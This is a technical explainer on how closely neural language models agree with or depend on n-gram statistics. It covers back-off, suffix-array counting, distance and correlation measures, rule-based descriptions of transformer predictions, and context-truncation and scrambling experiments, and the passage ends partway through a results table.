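# How far neural language models rely on n-gram statistics: measurement across model size, training length, data and architecture

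## What does relying on n-gram statistics mean for a neural language model?

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. An older kind, the n-gram model, estimates these probabilities by counting how often each word followed the last few words in a large body of text, called the corpus. Modern language models, including the ones behind chatbots, are neural networks. They learn the same task from similar text, but they don't store a table of counts, and what they do store is hard to interpret. Their predictions are still often close to those of n-gram models. Researchers have spent about a decade measuring how close, and how this varies with network size, training length, training text and architecture. They often say that neural models "rely" on n-gram statistics, but they use the word to make several different claims.

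### Counting and backing off

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and n is its order. A unigram is a single word, a bigram is a pair and a trigram is a run of three. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous n−1 words and ignores everything before them. The estimate is a ratio of two counts, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}\, w_i)}{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

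C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus. The denominator is the count of the context, and the numerator is the count of the context followed by the word in question.

Jurafsky and Martin's toy corpus has three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Each sentence also has a marker at its start and another at its end. The end marker is something the model has to predict, so there are 17 items to count, 14 words and three end markers. Suppose a new text begins "Sam I". The estimates for two possible next words are:

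| Model | Context it uses | "am" | "do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 2/17 | 1/17 |
| Bigram | "I" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Trigram | "Sam I" | 1/1 | 0/1 |

More context makes the estimate sharper, and in this case too sharp. The trigram model gives "am" a probability of 1 after "Sam I" because "Sam I" occurs only once in the corpus. It gives "Sam I do not like green eggs" a probability of zero, since a sentence's probability is a product and one of its factors is zero. The sentence is fine but happens not to appear in the corpus.

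Real corpora have the same problem. In *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017) checked how many of the n-grams in a separate test text had occurred in a training corpus of about a million words. All of the unigrams had, but only 81% of the bigrams, 42% of the trigrams, 18% of the 4-grams and 8.6% of the 5-grams.

The usual remedy is back-off: where the long context fails, drop its oldest word and try again. The version that most matters for the study of neural models is "stupid back-off", which Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) introduced for machine translation:

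$$S(w \mid \text{context}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(\text{context}\; w)}{C(\text{context})} & \text{if } C(\text{context}\; w) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w \mid \text{context without its oldest word}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the toy corpus, "do" after "Sam I" now scores 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13. "Ham" after "I am" needs two steps back, since neither "I am ham" nor "am ham" occurs, and scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/17, or about 0.009. These scores are no longer probabilities. "Am" already scores 1 after "Sam I", so the scores of all possible next words add up to about 1.27. Brants and colleagues found that with enough data the method still comes close to the much more elaborate Kneser-Ney method. Kneser-Ney is one of a family of methods called smoothing, which move a little probability from sequences the corpus contains to sequences it lacks.

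*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) backs off differently, which matters when comparing studies. It shortens the context only if the context itself never occurs in the corpus. "Sam I" does occur, so under this rule "do" still gets a probability of zero, but the probabilities add up to one. *Infini-gram* also puts no limit on n, because its index can count sequences of any length in corpora that total 5 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words into which modern systems cut text).

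In one test, Liu and colleagues used 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. For over 90% of the positions in held-out documents, the four preceding tokens had occurred somewhere in the corpus, compared with 18% of 4-grams in Chelba and colleagues' million words. But a 5-gram model predicted only 29% of the tokens correctly, while a model that could use the longest matching context reached 47%. So a short context is a handicap even when the counts are plentiful. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a trigram model completing "London is the biggest city in" uses only "city in", so it misses "London", the one word that would have determined the answer.

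### Neural language models

A neural language model computes probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations governed by its parameters, which number from millions to trillions and start out random. During training, the model goes through the corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that number smaller, without explicitly counting n-grams. The average of these negative logarithms over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss.

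The earliest neural language models, from around 2001, kept the fixed window of n−1 words. The later families gave it up:

- Recurrent networks read one token at a time and fold each into a state, a list of numbers of fixed length that is all they retain of the text so far. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps and discards, which helps it hold on to distant words.
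- Transformers, the design of most large models today, keep a representation of every earlier token in their window and work out afresh, at each position, how much weight to give each one. This weighting is called attention.
- State-space models such as Mamba go back to a running state of fixed size, but update it with a simple step that depends on the current token and that runs efficiently over long texts.

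### Why the two should resemble each other

A network that learns by this procedure has a good reason to end up near the n-gram estimates, and the reason is easiest to see if the network can read only the previous n−1 words. Chelba and colleagues write the loss for that case by gathering together all the places in the corpus that share a context h:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{h} C(h) \sum_{w} f(w \mid h) \, \log P(w \mid h)$$

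T is the length of the corpus, f(w | h) is the share of the occurrences of h that w follows (the n-gram estimate), and P(w | h) is the network's own probability. The loss for each context is lowest when P equals f. In the toy corpus, for example, "I" is followed twice by "am" and once by "do". If the network gives "am" a probability of 1/2 and "do" the rest, the average loss at these three places is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.64 when the probability of "am" is 2/3, the bigram estimate, and rises to 0.84 at 0.9. Because of the factor C(h), a context that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that occurs once. Training therefore pushes the network towards the corpus frequencies strongly in common contexts and weakly in rare ones.

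Real networks read much more than n−1 words, which weakens the argument. In the toy corpus, "I" opens a sentence twice, and "am" follows it once. "I" also comes after "Sam" once, and "am" follows it there too. A network that reads the whole sentence and matches these frequencies perfectly will give "am" probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 after the three occurrences of "I". The average is 2/3, the bigram estimate, so the network matches the bigram frequency on average even though its prediction differs from the bigram model's at all three places.

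Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how much this matters in practice on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen trained two transformers of 160 million parameters, one in the normal way and one with its context limited to a single token. For each of the corpus's 22,800 distinct tokens, Nguyen compared what each model predicted, given only that token, with the bigram estimate. Both models came closer to the estimate for tokens that occurred more often in the corpus. The restricted model came much closer, as it had only bigrams to learn. The normal model learned a rougher version of the same statistics, although it was almost never given a token on its own during training.

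Nguyen sampled about six thousand contexts of seven tokens and compared five transformers' predictions with the 8-gram estimates. For contexts that occurred only once, some predictions matched the estimate well and others were almost completely different. Many of the worst mismatches disappeared when Nguyen instead used the estimate from whichever shorter context fitted best. In those cases the transformers were predicting roughly as a back-off model would, although no one had built back-off into them. Comparing predictions with shorter-context estimates worked best for contexts on which separate training runs gave similar predictions.

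Even leaving the loss function aside, there is reason to expect any good predictor to look somewhat like an n-gram model, because common words are likely to occur again and a word that has often followed a phrase is likely to follow it again. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) give this explanation in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* for the resemblance they found in transformers, in Mamba and in RWKV, a recent recurrent design. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests that learning such patterns may be rational for any predictive system. If that is right, we should expect a network that predicts well to resemble an n-gram model, and the resemblance tells us fairly little about how the network works.

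### Agreement, dependence and internal parts

In the weakest sense, "reliance" means agreement, where the neural model's predictions are close to those of an n-gram model. Researchers measure this with correlations, distances between probability distributions, or the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between 5-gram scores and the predictions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and of 0.44 for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The larger model's predictions are therefore less similar to 5-gram predictions. Because the comparison uses only outputs, it can't show whether either model uses 5-gram statistics. Any competent model will predict "America" after "the United States of", whatever method it uses. Nguyen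 calls the n-gram rules in the TinyStories study descriptions, not explanations. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule after seeing what the transformer had predicted, and the method provides no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

A model depends on n-gram information if its predictions change when someone alters that information or the internal parts that carry it. This is a stronger claim than agreement with an n-gram model, and showing it takes an intervention, such as training on text with different counts or disabling part of the network. A model can also depend on n-gram information without agreeing with an n-gram model. For example, a network could start from a bigram guess and then correct it heavily with the rest of the context. Its final predictions would differ greatly from a bigram model's, but it would still do badly without the guess.

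The remaining claim is that some identifiable parts of the network compute n-gram predictions. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found sets of parameters in trained transformers that are both necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions. They also showed that these parameters matter to the performance of the whole model, which is evidence for dependence as well. Michaelov and colleagues also cite work by Voita and colleagues on individual neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to a small number of specific n-grams, with more such neurons in the larger models. Finding a part that computes n-grams does not show how much it contributes to the network, since in principle it could contribute very little.

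Svete and Cotterell proved in 2024 that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but as *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out, that does not show that trained transformers rely on n-gram statistics in practice. In that paper's experiments, transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less well than simple counting techniques did, which gives the point some support.

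### Which text the counts come from

The counts so far have all come from the training corpus, but a model can also use statistics from the text in its prompt. If a story introduces a character named Tibor Vance, and "Vance" has followed "Tibor" four times by the second page, a bigram model with counts from the story alone will predict "Vance" after the next "Tibor", even if the name never appeared in training. Counts like these are in-context n-gram statistics, as opposed to corpus n-gram statistics. A network needs a different mechanism to use them because they have to come from the prompt, while corpus statistics must already be in the parameters. Transformers do this partly with "induction heads", attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that such components form only after a model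 has learned to predict corpus n-grams.

A model can learn to predict a language from its prompt, without having seen that language in training. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on synthetic data, then gave it Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese or Korean. Its loss began at eight bits per byte, the same as guessing uniformly among all byte values. After a million bytes of context, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. What the model learned from the prompt was not necessarily n-gram statistics.

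Most studies that compare neural models with n-gram models use corpus counts, and Nguyen's explicitly leaves in-context learning aside. But a model can still use in-context statistics when the test text repeats itself. Michaelov and colleagues tested their models on one word in each of many separate sentences, none of which occurred in the training data, and a single sentence has little room for repetition. Nguyen used whole unseen stories. In one of them the heroine is called Roxy, and after a few mentions a transformer can predict her name from the story itself, regardless of the corpus counts.

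## How is agreement between a neural model and n-gram statistics measured?

Researchers have a neural model and an n-gram model predict the same words, then calculate how much the predictions differ. They use several measures, and two predictions that are close by one measure may not be close by another.

### Distances between two predictions

Suppose the words "She opened the" occur twice in a corpus, once before "door" and once before "box". A 4-gram model with no back-off gives "door" and "box" a probability of 0.5 each and every other word zero. A neural model trained on the same corpus might give "door" 0.6, "box" 0.3 and "window" 0.1, though a real one would also spread a little probability over thousands of other words. For "door", "box" and "window", in that order, the neural prediction is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the n-gram prediction is q = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

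The variational distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p_w - q_w| = \frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2$$

The total variation distance between two predictions is the amount of probability that would have to move between words to turn one into the other. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they give probability to no word in common.

Top-1 agreement ignores everything except the word that each model ranks first. Nguyen defines it in a way that allows for ties:

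$$\text{top-1}(p,q) = \frac{|\text{argmax}(p) \cap \text{argmax}(q)|}{|\text{argmax}(p) \cup \text{argmax}(q)|}$$

Here argmax is the set of words that share the highest probability. For the neural model that set is "door", and for the n-gram model it is "door" and "box". The sets have one word in common out of two in total, so top-1 agreement is one half. Ties come up often because counts in rare contexts are small whole numbers, and two words can easily have the same count.

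KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with one of the two predictions supplying the weights:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q_w \log \frac{q_w}{p_w}$$

With the n-gram prediction first, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Window" adds nothing because its weight is zero. With the neural prediction first, "window" adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which makes the divergence infinite.

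A neural model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, while an n-gram model without smoothing gives most of them zero. KL divergence is therefore almost always infinite when the neural model comes first, so researchers who use it put the n-gram model first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compares transformers and LSTMs with unigram and bigram models in this way. It also computes the divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on the word that actually came next, which equals the ordinary training loss.

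Even in the finite direction, a few words can dominate the result. Suppose the neural model had given "door" 0.9, "box" only 0.001 and "window" the rest. The KL divergence would rise to 2.8 nats and the variational distance to about 0.5. If "box" fell to one in a million and "window" gained the difference, the KL divergence would reach 6.3 nats, while the variational distance would stay at about 0.5. A handful of positions can therefore account for most of an average over thousands. Nguyen preferred the variational distance because it has an upper limit and doesn't depend on which model goes first.

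*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a bigram score, which is the cross-entropy between the corpus's bigram frequencies and the transformer's predictions, averaged over 5,000 positions. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (uncertainty) of the n-gram prediction, which in the example is 0.164 + 0.693 = 0.857. Even a perfect copy of the bigram model would score above zero, so the paper compares the score with the entropy, the lowest value any model could reach.

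The divergence can also cover whole texts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* uses this version because it trains transformers on strings generated by n-gram models and tests whether they recover the generating model. The paper defines the KL divergence as a sum over all possible strings and, because there are infinitely many, estimates it on held-out strings.

Nguyen also tried the largest single difference in probability, which in the example is 0.2, the same as the variational distance. But this measure can miss disagreement when both predictions are very spread out. If one prediction is spread evenly over a thousand words and another over a thousand different words, the largest single difference is 0.001, which looks like near-perfect agreement, although the predictions share no words and their variational distance is 1. An untrained network spreads its probability over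 the whole vocabulary, so early in training it would seem to agree with many bad n-gram predictions.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In Chang and Bergen's test text, the bigram and unigram models were 3.86 bits apart on average (a bit is the unit for base-two logarithms, about 0.69 nats). A network that had learned how common each word is, but nothing about word pairs, would be about 3.86 bits from the bigram model, so a network has to get closer than that to show agreement with bigrams in particular. Chang and Bergen found that their networks did move towards the bigram model early in training, and attributed this mostly to the networks learning word frequencies.

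Another baseline is how much predictions differ by chance between training runs. Nguyen trained the same transformer five times, with the data in a different order each time, and measured the average variational distance between the runs' predictions for each context. Variational distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two predictions is at most the sum of their distances to any third prediction. If two runs are 0.4 apart, no n-gram prediction can be closer than 0.2 to both. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so it gives no such simple limit.

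### Counting sequences in very large corpora

These measurements need n-gram counts, which are hard to store for modern corpora. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of all the 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and the tables grow quickly with n. Their search engine, infini-gram, instead stores the text and a suffix array, which is a sorted list of positions in the text, and computes each count on request.

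Their toy example is the string "aabaca". For each of its six positions, take the text from that position to the end. Then put these six pieces in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca |
| 3 | 1 | abaca |
| 4 | 3 | aca |
| 5 | 2 | baca |
| 6 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The engine doesn't need to store the right-hand column because it can look up the text at any position. Sorting puts the pieces that begin with "a" next to each other, in ranks 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only rank 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, and the bigram estimate for "b" after "a" is 1/4.

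To count a sequence, the engine needs only the first and last ranks at which it appears. It finds each by binary search, checking the middle of the list to see which half contains the answer and repeating on that half. In a corpus of 360 billion tokens, each search takes about 39 halvings. The length of the sequence hardly affects the time, because the engine spends most of it fetching data from disk. On the Pile, Liu and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds for a pair of tokens and 14 for a run of a thousand. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list, or about 2.5 terabytes for the Pile.

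Liu and colleagues used the engine to measure agreement on text that neural models generate. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of documents from the Pile's validation set, then measured the share of generated tokens to which the longest-match n-gram model gave a probability above 0.5. To keep the n-gram model from simply copying, they first removed any training document that shared at least 80% of its 13-token sequences with the evaluation text. Overall, the share for the neural models' text was close to the 47% that the same n-gram model reaches on human-written documents. Agreement fell when tokens were sampled more randomly from the neural models' probabilities.

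They also mixed the two models' probabilities to see whether the mixture predicted text better than the neural model alone. Mixing helps most where the n-gram counts contain predictive information that the neural model lacks. GPT-J, a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, the corpus the n-gram counts came from. Adding the counts still lowered its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on the Pile's test set from 6.51 to 5.85, so GPT-J's parameters did not hold everything in those counts.

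### Correlation and regression on single words

Michaelov and colleagues needed only one probability from each model at each position, that of the word that actually came next. This suits stupid back-off, whose scores for all possible next words don't add up to one, so that a distance between whole distributions would be hard to interpret. They collected 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some point in its training) separately. The models came from three families:

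| Family | Architecture | Parameters | Corpus | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | ten sizes, 14 million to 12 billion | the Pile | ten per size up to 410 million, one per size above |
| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117 million and 345 million | OpenWebText | four per size |
| Parc | transformer, Mamba and RWKV | 160, 130 and 169 million | OpenWebText | six per architecture |

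OpenWebText is a public collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to. Runs of the same model differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The team trained the Parc models itself and gave all three architectures the same sequences at the same steps.

Michaelov and colleagues took their test words from FineWeb, another large collection of web text. They kept sentences that began with a capital letter, had no other capitals, and occurred in neither training corpus. They picked one word at random from each sentence, in fifth place or later, and cut the sentence off there. They checked that the shortened version was also missing from both corpora, so that no model could get the word right by recalling the exact sentence. They kept only words that were a single token for every model, which left 77,999 for the main analysis and about 80,000 more in two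 held-out sets. These filters make the test easier to interpret but also narrower. The capitals rule removes nearly all names, and the single-token rule favours common words because tokenizers tend to break up rare ones.

For each word, the team computed stupid back-off scores for n from 1 to 5, using counts from the neural model's training corpus. Each word needs at most nine counts, five for the sequences that end in the word and four for the contexts before it. The main set needs about 700,000 counts, which would take under three hours to look up at the speeds Liu and colleagues measured. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the team counted whole words. This introduced a small error in the unigram scores, which are too low because they divide a count of words by a total in tokens. The error shifts the logarithm of every unigram score by the same amount, so it doesn't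 change their correlations. It can only distort the scores for longer n-grams that back off all the way to a single word.

They then took the logarithms of both sets of numbers and computed the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x is the n-gram log-score of a test word, y is the neural model's log-probability for it, and the bars mark averages over all the test words. The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if x and y are not equal. For example, if the n-gram scores of three words are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the neural model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002, the correlation is 1 although the neural model's probabilities are twice as high. So a high correlation means that the neural model gives high and low probabilities to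 the same words as the n-gram model, by roughly proportional amounts. The two models' probabilities can still differ, and the correlation leaves out the words that didn't occur, such as "window" in the earlier example.

A rank correlation is an even weaker test, since it compares only how the model and the n-gram statistics rank the words. Michaelov and colleagues report it as a check. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* uses it as the main measure, but its 5-gram scores come from Wikipedia, while the Pythia models it tests were trained on the Pile.

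The n-gram scores also overlap with one another. A common word tends to have a high unigram score and a high 5-gram score, especially as back-off can turn a 5-gram score into a discounted unigram score. Some of the correlation with 5-grams could therefore be due to word frequency alone. To separate the two, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_1 x_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_5 x_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s s$$

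The last predictor, s, measures how similar the word's meaning is to its context. It uses fastText, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The score is based on the angle between the test word's list and the average of the context words' lists. After "The chef poured the soup into the", "bowl" should score higher than "lawyer".

They rescaled all the variables to the same spread so that the coefficients would be comparable. β₁ is then the effect of a word's frequency with its 5-gram score and similarity held fixed. If it is positive, the neural model gives common words more probability than their 5-gram scores would suggest. The three predictors accounted for at least half of the variation in the neural model's log-probabilities (R²) at every checkpoint after the first steps of training, and for as much as 98%. R² was almost the same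 on held-out words, so the regression had not simply fitted the noise in the main set.

The R² of 98% comes from an early point in training, when the predictions follow word frequency most closely, so it does not show that three simple quantities explain nearly everything a language model does. The fit also barely changed when the counts came from the other corpus, which the model had not been trained on. The regression must therefore pick up mostly statistics that any large collection of English web text shares. This makes it good evidence of agreement with English n-gram statistics, but poor evidence that a model has stored the counts of its own training data. It also does not measure dependence, because nobody altered the models' internals or their training text.

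The choice of test items probably matters more. Each neural model read only the first part of one sentence. The 5-gram model used the last four words of it, so the neural model often had only a few extra words. A longer text would give it much more, such as the topic or names from earlier pages. Agreement is likely to be higher on single sentences than on whole documents, but the study can't show by how much.

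*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* partly fills this gap by applying the same counts and the same back-off to connected text, with 2,449 words from 55 short passages and 43,251 words from a novel. The Pythia models' correlation with unigram scores still rose and then fell over training. But the paper is about how long people look at each word while reading, so it doesn't settle how much the surrounding text lowers agreement.

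In the same paper, neural models at their best matched reading times slightly better than the raw n-gram scores did. One explanation the paper offers is that neural models have learned a better way of smoothing than stupid back-off, which is very crude. If so, some of the difference between a neural model and an n-gram model comes from the back-off method, and low agreement does not prove that the neural model relies on more than n-gram statistics.

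### Describing each prediction with a rule

Nguyen widened the n-gram side instead. An ordinary n-gram model looks up the most recent words exactly as they stand. Nguyen's rules treat each token of the context in one of three ways. They can keep it (written +), drop it as if it were not there (−), or marginalise it (\*), which means leaving its place in the sequence but letting any token fill it. After this treatment the context becomes a pattern, α, and the rule's prediction for the next token t is a ratio of counts, as before:

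$$R_{\alpha}(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha\, t\}}{\#\{\alpha\, *\}}$$

The numerator counts the places in the corpus where t follows the pattern, and the denominator counts the places where any token does. Nguyen modelled the three options loosely on attention in a transformer. Keeping a token is like attending to it, and dropping it is like ignoring it. Marginalising covers cases where some token must be present but which one matters little, as when "tired" in "the tired dog" could be "brown" or "furry".

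Take the context "the tired dog" and an invented corpus in which the word "dog" occurs only in these sequences: "the tired dog slept" twice, "the brown dog slept" once, "the brown dog barked" three times, "the dog slept" twice and "the dog barked" eight times. Suppose a transformer gives "slept" 0.55 and "barked" 0.45. Four of the possible rules then give:

| Rule | What it looks up | "slept" | "barked" | Distance from the transformer |
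|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | "the tired dog" | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0.45 |
| − − + | "dog" | 5/16 | 11/16 | 0.24 |
| + − + | "the dog" | 2/10 | 8/10 | 0.35 |
| + \* + | "the", any token, "dog" | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0.05 |

The distances are variational distances. The + + + rule is the ordinary 4-gram estimate, and it fits worst because it rests on only two occurrences. The closest rule is + \* +, which pools occurrences of the tired dogs and the brown dogs, so Nguyen's method would describe this prediction with that rule. Top-1 agreement gives + + + the higher score of 1, because it ranks "slept" first, as the transformer does, while + \* + scores one half because it has a tie.

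The held-out story about Roxy contains the sentence "Roxy loved to climb", but the transformer's first choice after "to" was "play". The best rule also ranked "play" first. It kept the full stop before Roxy's name, marginalised the name and kept "loved to", so in effect it looked up what characters in the corpus love to do when a sentence begins that way.

The main test used a transformer of 160 million parameters, which Nguyen had trained for four epochs (full passes through the data) on TinyStories, and 100 held-out stories of about 22,000 tokens in total. At every token, Nguyen worked out the predictions of all the rules in a set, picked the rule with the smallest variational distance from the transformer's prediction, and recorded whether the two ranked the same token first. With at most seven tokens of context, the averages were:

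| Rule set | What the rules may do | Top-1 agreement | Average variational distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain back-off | use the longest recent context found in the corpus | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| Suffix rules | use the last few tokens, any number up to seven | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Keep-or-drop rules | keep or drop each token | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| Full set | keep, drop or marginalise each token | 78.0% | 0.274 |

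Nguyen calls the method in the first row stupid back-off, but it uses infini-gram's rule for when to shorten the context. With a larger transformer on Wikipedia, the rule sets ranked in the same order, with 43.9% for back-off and 65.0% for the full set.

The best rule matched the transformer's first choice 78% of the time, while that first choice matched the actual next token in the story 69.6% of the time. But Nguyen chose each rule from several hundred after seeing the transformer's prediction, which favors a match.

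In the first two rows of the table, agreement rises from 56.7% with plain back-off to 65.6% when the best suffix rule is chosen at each position. Plain back-off always uses some run of the most recent tokens, so its prediction is always one of the suffix rules' predictions too. The gain therefore comes entirely from choosing the context length after seeing the transformer's prediction, not from richer statistics. Some of the gain may be real, if the transformer does rely on shorter contexts at those positions. Some of it must be luck, because the best of eight candidates (no context, or one to seven tokens) will usually be closer to any target than a single candidate fixed beforehand. The further gain to 78% combines richer statistics with even more candidates, and the table can't separate their effects.

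Nguyen describes an extreme case in which the rule set has one rule for every word in the vocabulary, and each rule gives its own word a probability of 1. Some rule would always share the transformer's top-ranked word, so top-1 agreement would be 100% even though the rules describe nothing about the transformer. Variational distance partly guards against this. If the transformer splits its probability evenly between two words, a rule that gives one of them a probability of 1 is at a distance of 0.5. The distances in the table fall as the rule sets grow, which Nguyen takes as a sign that the larger sets describe the predictions better. That is a fair answer to the extreme case, but adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest rule, so some decrease was to be expected.

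The 78% is best read as a rough ceiling, because a method that chose from the same rules without seeing the transformer's prediction would be unlikely to beat it by much and could easily do a lot worse. The ceiling is only rough because rules were selected by distance, not by whether their first choices matched the transformer's. When Nguyen measured distance by the largest single difference in probability instead, the figure rose to 78.9%. Even with the best rule at every token, an average of about 27% of the probability was still on the wrong words. At another point in Roxy's story, where the text reads "She climbed", the transformer's first choice after "She" was "would". The closest rule in the full set looked up "loved to climb", any one token, then "She", and ranked "climb" first.

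## How can an experiment show dependence as well as agreement?

An experiment can look for dependence by cutting or scrambling the text that the model reads, by testing the model on artificial text that has only the n-gram statistics of real text, or by switching off part of the network. All three methods can mislead, since a model may do badly because it lacks information it uses, or only because the experimenter has given it something unlike anything in its training.

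### Cutting and scrambling the context

Deleting everything before the last n−1 words does not change an n-gram model's predictions. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested how such deletions affect LSTMs in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained the networks normally on two small corpora, the Penn Treebank (about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles) and WikiText-2 (about two million words of Wikipedia), then gave them only the most recent tokens at test time. To come within 1% of their perplexity on the full text, the networks needed about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. So these LSTMs depended on text far beyond the reach of a 5-gram model. For determiners such as "the", only the last 10 tokens mattered, while words that occurred fewer than 800 times in training needed more than 200.

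Khandelwal and colleagues also shuffled 20-token spans of the context. This raised the loss a lot if the span was right before the predicted word and very little if it was further back. Shuffling or reversing all the words beyond the last 50 tokens did not affect the loss, but replacing them with random text did. The LSTM used distant text roughly as a list of words that indicate the topic.

The sensitivity to word order at short range is what we would expect from a network that relies on n-grams, but also from one that parses the sentence, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in both their n-grams and their parses. Cutting and scrambling show which stretch of text a model depends on, but not how it uses that text.

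There is also a problem with the size of the effects. These LSTMs had never seen shuffled or truncated text in training, so some of the damage may come from the strangeness of the input. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore treat their losses as upper bounds. The alternative is to train a new network under the restriction, which is what Chelba and colleagues had done a year earlier. Their n-gram LSTMs read only the previous n−1 words, both in training and in testing. On the Penn Treebank, the perplexities (lower is better) were:

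| Model | Context it can read | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram model | 4 words | 143 |
| LSTM, 5-gram | 4 words | 106 |
| LSTM, 9-gram | 8 words | 93 |
| LSTM, 13-gram | 12 words | 90 |
| LSTM, unrestricted within the sentence | back to the start of the sentence | 95 |
| LSTM, unrestricted | everything so far | 84 |

The restricted LSTMs in the table also cannot read earlier sentences. With eight words of context, the LSTM matched the one that could read the whole sentence, but not the one that could read earlier sentences too. When Chelba and colleagues let the 13-gram LSTM read across sentence boundaries, its best perplexity was 87, close to the 84 of the LSTM that could read earlier sentences. They concluded that an LSTM's memory is about 9 to 13 words long.

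The first two rows matter more for n-gram reliance. The Kneser-Ney model and the 5-gram LSTM read the same four words, and the LSTM did far better, so a network with a very short context can still do something quite different from looking up counts. This advantage disappeared on the much larger One Billion Words benchmark, where the 5-gram LSTM scored 70 and the Kneser-Ney model 68, although Chelba and colleagues had not tuned the restricted LSTMs for that corpus. Plausibly, the LSTM was mainly better at guessing in rare contexts, and a small corpus has many of them.

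Khandelwal and colleagues cut a trained network's context to 13 tokens at test time on the Penn Treebank, and perplexity rose 25% above its full-context value. Chelba and colleagues trained a network with 13 tokens of context, and its perplexity was about 8% above the full-context value. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in training. Cutting the context at test time measures how much a trained network depends on the missing text, with some added damage from unfamiliar input. Retraining measures how much the missing text is worth to a network that never had it, which can be less, because a network can depend heavily on text it could have learned to do without.

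O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied the retraining approach to scrambled text. They trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model read up to 512 ordinary tokens before the word to be predicted, plus 512 earlier tokens that the researchers had altered in some way. They trained a separate set of models for each alteration and calculated the share of the usable information that it removed:

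$$\text{information removed} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{absent}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Each L is the loss of a model trained with the earlier tokens in that condition. Suppose the loss is 4.10 without the earlier tokens, 4.00 with them intact and 4.04 with them shuffled. Shuffling has then removed 40% of what the earlier tokens had to offer. The actual results, for words up to 256 tokens after the altered text and for words 256 to 512 tokens after it, included these:

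| Alteration of the earlier text | Up to 256 tokens later | 256 to 512 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words, keeping each block intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each block of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

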